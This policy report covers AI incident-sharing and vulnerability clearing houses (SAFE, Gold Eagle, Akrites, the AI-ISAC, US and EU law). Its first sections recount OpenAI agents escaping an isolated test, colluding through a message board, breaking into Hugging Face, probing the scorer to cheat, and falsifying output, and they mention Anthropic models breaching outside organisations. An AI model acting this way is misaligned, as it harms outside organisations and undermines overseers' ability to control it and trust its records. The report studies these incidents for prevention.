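Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's longer technical report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's faulty tests back to April.

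| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic runs faulty tests in which its models break into three outside organisations | The public learns of it at the end of July |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training that did not allow it | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes a shared OpenAI service, which the company repairs and rebuilds | OpenAI's security team knows of the crash, but its leaders don't realise what the agents have been doing |
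| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public, but not who ran the agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI still doesn't know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's security team |
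| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that its models also used four accounts on four other services | The public, while OpenAI is still notifying service owners |
| End of July | Anthropic discloses its break-ins | The public |
| Early August | The UK's AISI reports harmful activity by both companies' models | The public |

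Willison puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face a day earlier, on 16 July. Whichever date is right, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its part in it, then about a day to tell the public. Hugging Face had to detect the attack without any warning from OpenAI.

### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack came in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how significant these observations were. They had the damaged service rebuilt, which incidentally deleted the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several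 such signs.

OpenAI shared one lesson before the attack by telling JFrog about a vulnerability in its software, which the agents had exploited. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, made so that JFrog could patch the vulnerability. But other developers also needed to know that agents in separate tests might start working together, and a vulnerability report has no obvious place for that. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) includes a similar point from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

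SAFE's draft would give members four business days to send a first report. Under that deadline, a report on the OpenAI agents' first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, would have been due by 1 June, 40 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Other developers could have checked their own tests in that time. But the warning did not reach the right people even within OpenAI, so it probably would not have reached an outside exchange either.

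In mid-July, OpenAI missed a second chance when it did not recognise its own agents from Hugging Face's public announcement. According to Willison, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

If the two companies had compared such details on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents two or three days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. This is an inference, and OpenAI might not yet have collected the credentials it needed for a match. The case still suggests that an exchange should be able to compare technical evidence quickly as well as circulate written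 lessons.

Anthropic's case could have provided an even earlier warning, but only if the company noticed the break-ins soon after they happened. Anthropic disclosed them about ten days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted it to check its past tests, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. If the announcement did prompt the check, publication helped uncover other break-ins, but too late to prevent them.

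### Different causes and a shared contractor

Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left its tests connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE. One of the attacks reached the systems of a real cybersecurity company. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

According to OpenAI, its agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape a test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and it had not applied its usual safeguards and monitoring to the test. A warning to check whether test agents could reach real systems might have helped both companies, whereas a report on the vulnerabilities would not have corrected Anthropic's configuration.

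Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the red-teaming company Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. This links Irregular to at least one other incident involving OpenAI, but not to Anthropic's tests. Connecting it to those tests would require evidence from one of the companies.

One mistake in a shared contractor's test set-up could affect several developers. The contractor might be the first to notice the pattern, but confidentiality clauses could stop it from warning its other clients. SAFE would be open to independent researchers and tool suppliers as well as AI developers, so a contractor might be able to report such a problem directly.

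Muncaster reports that AISI found models from both OpenAI and Anthropic engaging in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, which suggests that the problem extended beyond one test.

### What the August reports made public

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The same day, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research released a 91-page study of how the agents behaved.

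METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood under the same title, attributes most of the activity to a model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, publicly available by the time of the report, accounted for roughly 5 percent of it.

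The study also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for that. A company that relied on the first account might have focused on hiding answer keys. Dubach argues that such changes don't mean public reporting has failed, as long as the corrections are dated.

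OpenAI's most useful finding for other developers may be about impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Developers can look for such tasks in their own tests and train agents to stop or ask for help when they get stuck.

OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These results support extending the protections to internal tests. They are weaker evidence that the protections would catch a different kind of attack, because OpenAI produced the results after the event and had used what it learned to improve its monitors.

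The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, had unusually close access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had first offered two days, but later invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

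Their access still had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, so they could not investigate the warning signs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July onwards. They also had no mandate to assess how far the break-in went, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

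There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission will probably face some of this pressure.

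A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US plane crash, by law if necessary. METR also wants deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and could take weeks or months.

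Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's report, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. Some omissions may be sensible, since attackers can also read these reports. SAFE's designers would likewise have to decide what to leave out of each report.

### What SAFE would ask of its members

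The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the first draft of the proposal for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the draft with other alliance members. Under the draft, members would report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission or exposes confidential information. They would also report any AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission.

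Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report a break-in even if it happened because the agent believed it was in a simulation. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed.

Members would also report certain near misses. People disagree about which ones should count, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own definition includes any event that could have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, which would probably have counted. A narrower definition might have excluded their actions until they entered another company's system, when a report would have been too late to help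 prevent the break-in.

According to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, the draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data the incident may have exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security and legal limits allow |
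| 90 days | Report on progress with the fixes |

These deadlines would have changed little after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. Its confidential report would have been due on 24 July, counting from 20 July, but OpenAI disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. SAFE could have made more difference in May if OpenAI's staff had known that such events were reportable.

Members would have to preserve the agent's instructions, its actions, the tools it used and its access rights. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can log what it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. In the Hugging Face case, more than 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications were small and easy to notice, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original records. Even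 so, a company would need to keep its logs where the agent could not change them.

The first report would go to SAFE in confidence. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", though a company that feared a regulator would care how much those observers could read. SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend protections. It might also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies could use directly.

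The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings. This matters because the reports could reveal competitors' weaknesses. But TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary on the draft, notes that SAFE still has no governance structure and that nobody has formally adopted it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in early September. At that time, its *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* described SAFE as something the alliance was expected to produce. SAFE therefore had a detailed draft but no record of handling incidents.

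OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the alliance, so SAFE would not automatically cover the two companies whose models prompted it. But both support Akrites, a Linux Foundation project for fixing open-source software, so they are evidently willing to cooperate on security through the foundation.

### How NASA's system protects people who report

The Linux Foundation names NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of what SAFE could achieve, and Boitano told Axios that it was the model for SAFE. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have used the NASA system to report unsafe events and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

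A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, without causing a collision, can report the mistake to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts can call with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, remove other identifying details from the report and add it to a database that anyone can search. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA can also alert the FAA or others who can correct it.

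The stamped strip helps a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. A pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record a violation. The protection covers only unintentional mistakes, and it excludes crimes and accidents. The FAA also must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. TinyFish's term for this, "codified immunity", overstates the protection, but pilots still have a practical reason to report.

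| Feature | NASA's system | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Mostly organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot penalise the reporter | SAFE, with no independent holder of the data chosen |
| Names | NASA removes them before a report enters the database | Confidential reports, with names removed from shared findings |
| Protection from penalties | Limited, for unintentional violations | None |
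| Events covered | Unsafe events and near misses, with no protection for accidents | Near misses and actual break-ins |

The exchange has no chosen recipient for companies' evidence, which should be the easiest problem to fix. The alliance could appoint an organisation that neither sells nor regulates AI, though its members would have to agree on whom to trust and who should pay. Until they appoint one, a company cannot know who would read its most damaging evidence.

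Removing names would be harder for SAFE than for NASA, because thousands of pilots might make the same mistake but only a few companies could run more than a thousand advanced agents at once. Removing OpenAI's name from a report of such an attack would hardly have hidden who was involved. SAFE would also need to keep a record of who sent each report for at least 90 days to follow up on the fixes, whereas NASA can return the pilot's strip once its analysts have asked their questions. SAFE could protect members better by combining several similar incidents in one bulletin, but this might delay the warning to companies.

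The lack of legal protection is probably the greatest obstacle. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A customer who sues after a break-in might therefore obtain the logs the company preserved for SAFE and its candid account of what went wrong. US law on sharing cyber threat information may protect part of a report, but not necessarily an account of a company's own agents attacking someone else.

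Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is some evidence of goodwill, but NVIDIA helped write the proposal, and he spoke before any member had to report an embarrassing incident. The low rate of reporting to ISACs in 2002 is less encouraging. Companies with good safety records may also be more willing to join than those with the most incidents to report.

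Another problem is that full protection would let a company that broke into a hospital's systems escape responsibility by filing a form. NASA's system excludes crimes and accidents, and the NTSB investigates accidents separately. SAFE could likewise seek protection for prompt reports of near misses while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm. This would also encourage companies to report while a warning can still prevent a break-in, as one might have in May.

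Boitano's flight recorder is a tool that investigators use mainly after accidents, whereas NASA's system depends on what people choose to report. The METR and Redwood study was closer to an accident investigation, though without an investigator's legal powers. SAFE's draft combines voluntary reporting with detailed evidence from serious incidents. Companies may be less willing to report near misses to a body that also collects evidence of break-ins.

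### Channels that already exist

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to do so. The group is small enough for developers to discuss details they would never publish, but most companies that use AI are outside it, as are victims such as Hugging Face. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another or whether they act on the warnings.

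MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is open to more organisations. MITRE launched it in October 2024 with more than 15 companies, as an extension of its work on ATLAS. An organisation submits an incident through a website, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with trusted participants. Contributors can be considered for membership, which gives them a reason to report. But the reporting form is long, and MITRE, like SAFE, cannot promise that a regulator will overlook a reported mistake.

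OpenAI's public posts about the Hugging Face attack illustrate the gaps that Gekker and colleagues found in existing channels. OpenAI says it notified Hugging Face, the maker of the exploited software and the owners of other services its models had used, but it mentions neither the Forum nor MITRE. It may have told them privately, but a company outside those groups that was running similar tests would still have had to wait for the public announcement.

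## Clearing houses for vulnerabilities that AI finds

Break-ins by AI agents are still rare, but AI tools now report vulnerabilities in ordinary software every day, faster than maintainers can check and patch them. In 2025 the main problem was invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote that July that only about 5 percent of the reports curl had received that year described real vulnerabilities.

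By 2026 many more of the reports were correct. That spring, Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were correct, but duplicate reports from different people now arrived daily, which he said had never happened before. Most of the Mythos reports that reviewers checked were also correct. These figures come from different projects and tools, so they don't measure a single trend, but they suggest that real findings have become as much of a burden as false ones.

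Junk reports still do damage, partly by crowding out good ones. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes an experienced researcher who expects to stop sending original work to some bounty programmes because they can't tell him apart from people with no credibility. Junk reports have also reached CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes a sharp fall in the quality of its data.

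Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said in June that fewer than 5 percent of the thousands of confirmed open-source vulnerabilities found in recent months had been patched. His company sells help with this problem, but the figure is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's count for Anthropic's reports. Both may be slightly too low. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, complains in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that Anthropic's public count of fixes had not changed since 22 May.

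In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money and use it to help maintainers sort and fix what AI tools report. Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of reaching hundreds of thousands of projects. Split evenly among 100,000 projects, the grants would come to $125 each, so most projects will have to benefit through shared tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

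### How much sorting can help

A clearing house saves maintainers time by checking reports and removing duplicates before passing them on. A simple calculation shows what that is worth:

fixes per month = (hours available − reports × hours to check each) / hours per fix

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volunteer has 60 hours a month for security and receives 40 reports, of which ten are duplicates, ten are false and 20 are real. Each report takes an hour to check and each fix takes five hours. Checking all 40 reports leaves 20 hours, enough for four fixes. If a clearing house forwards only the 20 real reports, checking them leaves 40 hours, enough for eight fixes, but 12 real vulnerabilities still join the backlog every month. If each report also came with a tested patch that cut the time for a fix to two hours, the volunteer could fix all 20.

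Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks that Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing house, may be working on the wrong bottleneck. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination doesn't provide more engineers or more time to install patches. US federal agencies already miss deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities on an official list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used.

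Experts disagree about how much checking these reports still need. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, calls the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at filtering what models like Mythos produce. Moussouris says people still do most of the checking. Lorenc's point probably holds for companies with strong models and trained staff, but volunteers also get reports from people who have neither.

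### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to coordinate the repair of important open-source software. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase and the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone. Several members already use AI to search for vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. Organisations join by contributing engineers or money to open-source security. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding.

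Suppose two Akrites members' AI tools find the same vulnerability in a file-compression library. Without coordination, each company might write to the maintainer separately and propose a different patch. Under Akrites, a shared response team handles both findings through a single disclosure process and works out one fix with the maintainer in confidence. The fix goes into the library's own code, on the maintainer's terms. If the library no longer has a maintainer, Akrites acts as the maintainer of last resort and repairs the latest version. It also helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, install the patch before attackers can use the flaw.

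To recognise duplicates, the team can use the standards Akrites has adopted. CVE numbers identify known vulnerabilities, and the CWE catalogue classifies the type of mistake. But a new vulnerability has no CVE number yet, so someone still has to compare the affected code.

The maintainer is the first outsider to hear of a finding, but it is less clear who hears next. Helping operators before attackers strike could mean giving some of them early notice, and a bank that belongs to Akrites might then be protected sooner than one that doesn't. The launch announcement contained no rule about early notice. It also didn't include the number of vulnerabilities handled, so Akrites started with strong backing but no public record.

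Pat Opet, the security chief at JPMorganChase, wants Akrites to judge itself by how many patches users install rather than how many it publishes.

### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearing house on 2 June 2026, in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The White House (2026) announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury hosts it and runs it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War, the renamed defence department. Much of the work depends on CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University and on VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling vulnerability reports.

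Gold Eagle's work is meant to begin before anyone reports anything. Participants coordinate their scanning so that they don't all search the same software. When an AI tool finds something, the process has roughly these steps:

1. The finder submits a report. AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and anyone may report a vulnerability through VINCE.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and merges it with any duplicates.
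3. If the report meets the standard for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, where the finder, the vendor and the coordinators can discuss it.
4. Engineers from industry and government decide which vulnerabilities are most urgent and work on fixes.
5. The vendor releases a patch, and Gold Eagle passes the information to agencies and infrastructure operators.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* gives CISA's account of steps two and three. An official described the joint team of engineers in a briefing covered by The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Vendors usually learn of a vulnerability before the public does, and CISA aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Finders can report anonymously, but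 then they can't join the discussion of the case.

The procedure for submitting reports has changed several times. In July officials described VINCE as the core of the programme, open to anyone. In August CISA presented Gold Eagle as a layer that sorts large volumes of AI-generated reports, and Mondaq quotes its advice to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. Then the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carried a notice that CISA would launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require all reports to the agency to go there after 17 November. A researcher who learned the procedure in July could easily have sent a report to the wrong place after that date.

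The government has published little about results. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no count and named no companies. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open AI models are taking part, without naming them. Anthropic has said it will participate. Moussouris urged the government to record patching rates and times before the programme grew, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped.

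In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she also warned that CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Lorenc expects most finders to keep contacting vendors and maintainers first, and to use Gold Eagle only for problems that need national coordination. Gold Eagle can't stop researchers who don't take part from scanning the same software, but Moussouris thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

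Several experts would have preferred to strengthen existing efforts. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor points out that Congress gave the job of warning about vulnerabilities to CISA, which has since lost many of its staff and partnerships. The Treasury has a reason to be involved, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but it has not worked long with the researchers and maintainers who send in reports. Gold Eagle also overlaps with private projects, including Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, which coordinates findings in open-source software, and Lightwell, through which IBM and Red Hat sell fixes.

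The best argument for a government role is that government can help after a patch exists. Intelligence agencies may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which could help a water utility decide what to fix first. The government can also tell operators how to protect an old industrial system that nobody can patch. It could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions of software. This would fill a gap, because Akrites promises to repair only the latest version of an abandoned package. Moussouris cautions that no single order of repairs from a central body would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

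### The AI-ISAC that has yet to open

Gold Eagle and Akrites handle software vulnerabilities. Neither is designed for jailbreaks or for new attack methods that have no patch to distribute. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a body that might handle these, an AI-ISAC that would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

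An AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about autonomous malware or weaknesses in AI models.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't later feel it needed to create "a separate, parallel group". Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he also told the audience the government didn't want to copy what private companies were already doing.

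The federal AI-ISAC already overlaps, at least in name, with the private AI-ISAC on Zenity's map, which was operating before the federal one had launched. A company that receives an invitation from "the AI-ISAC" has to check which one sent it. Gold Eagle moved faster than the federal AI-ISAC and launched publicly six weeks after an executive order. The order gave the Treasury 30 days, and CERT/CC already had a platform, while the federal AI-ISAC had no deadline and no obvious organization to host it.

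The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre for AI threats is unnecessary. It writes that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and malware don't have their own centres. Existing centres already discuss AI threats with their members and share information with one another through a national council. The government can share any intelligence it has about these threats with them today.

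The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in keeping this work, but its argument is convincing for cases where attackers use AI against ordinary companies. A bank that receives AI-written phishing emails needs advice from people who know banking. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI models themselves, because Gekker and colleagues found gaps in how existing channels serve AI developers. A working group of AI developers inside an existing ISAC might meet both needs and cost less than a new body, if the developers joined.

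### What the law protects

All these bodies depend on companies volunteering information that could embarrass them or help someone sue them. The main protection in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats in the way the Act prescribes, and it exempts exchanges between companies from antitrust law. The public can't use freedom of information requests to obtain what companies share. A company also keeps any attorney-client privilege over documents it sends to the government.

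The Act is in force until 11 December 2026, but Congress has not renewed it reliably. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it through a series of short extensions with brief gaps between them. The latest was in the stopgap budget that Defense One (2026) reported in September. The House has passed a defence bill whose section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk. The White House announced Gold Eagle the same day, and an official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

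Even while the Act is in force, its protection isn't guaranteed. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. It advises companies to check whether their report must go through a designated federal channel. Companies can also consider a separate programme for information about critical infrastructure, which keeps submissions out of public records and limits how regulators may use them.

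Independent researchers have weaker protection. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. This is a policy, not a law, so a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

The doubts are greatest when a vulnerability has no fix. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, says companies may hesitate to report one to the government because they know so little about how it would protect them. He wants Congress to add protection for companies that report their own problems in good faith.

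Critics see a similar gap in ANCHOR-CI, the council that CISA designed to replace an older framework for meetings between government and infrastructure operators. The old framework dated from 2006 and had no explicit focus on cybersecurity, while the new one lets CISA form groups on particular topics. Critics worry about liability for what members say at the meetings. The 2015 Act might not cover all of it, because it protects only the sharing of threat information and defensive measures. A utility manager's admission at a meeting that the company put off repairs to save money is probably neither, and a customer who later sues would want to use it as evidence.

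### Who should hold the list

A clearing house gathers information that attackers want. Moussouris calls Gold Eagle's store of unpatched vulnerabilities a "bug jackpot", because a thief could steal them all from one place instead of having to break into more than a thousand organisations. Security organisations have exposed sensitive material before. CERT documents leaked in 2003, and CISA recently left keys to its cloud services in a public code repository for six months.

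Officials told The Record that they were building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without risking leaks. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that at launch they hadn't explained how they would protect the data or which agency would run the programme from day to day. The danger also depends on how long reports stay in the store:

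unpatched vulnerabilities on file = new reports per month × average months until a patch

If a clearing house received 500 new reports a month (an invented figure) and the average wait for a patch was three months, a thief could steal details of 1,500 unpatched vulnerabilities. Cutting the wait to one month would reduce that number to 500, so faster patching limits what a thief could steal as well as protecting the software. Akrites also has to keep confidential reports, so it faces the same risk, to a degree that depends on how many it accepts.

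Another fear is that a government might keep some vulnerabilities secret so that its own spies can use them. The executive order required the Treasury to consult the director of the National Security Agency, which both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The Department of War also sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC. Under rules published in 2017, American agencies that discover a vulnerability decide together whether to disclose it. The rules favour disclosure but allow agencies to keep a vulnerability secret when they have an overriding need for it.

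The Secretary of War said Gold Eagle's purpose was to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", and a case in VINCE normally involves the vendor. K&L Gates says that research institutes of this kind must act independently and in the public interest, which makes them suitable for holding companies' secrets, but that they also owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs. Gold Eagle passes only selected reports to VINCE. Most of the others may be duplicates or mistakes, but the White House did not publicly promise at the launch that every real vulnerability would reach its vendor. Finders can guard against this by also telling the vendor directly.

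Foreign companies have additional reasons for caution. A European or Asian software maker would be sending details of its vulnerabilities to a programme that includes the American military, without knowing which competitors also take part. It can stay out, since participation is voluntary and CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts, but researchers could still report flaws in its products. Akrites may win trust abroad more easily because a non-profit runs it and two of its founding members are European telecoms companies, though it also plans to coordinate with governments.

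Even American companies may hesitate to report frankly on what their models can do. In June, according to The Record, the administration forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. A developer might reasonably wonder whether the government would use such a report to help maintainers or to restrict the model.

### The European reporting duty

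Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a narrower set of vulnerabilities, those in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

| | Gold Eagle | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| Who reports | Mainly AI developers, infrastructure operators and researchers | The manufacturer |
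| What they report | Vulnerabilities found with AI, whether or not anyone has exploited them | Vulnerabilities under attack, and severe security incidents |
| Deadline for vulnerabilities | None | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Who receives it | CISA, the Treasury and their partners | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

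The narrower duty makes a leak less dangerous, because at least one attacker already knows about each vulnerability in the European reports. A thief could still spread that knowledge to many more attackers. The response team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries if there are good security reasons.

For the same reason, the European rules do little about the backlog that AI has created. Most of what Mythos found would not be reportable, because nobody was known to be exploiting it. The rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. If attackers start using a flaw in such a company's product, the company has one day to warn the European authorities, but it is not required to tell Gold Eagle.
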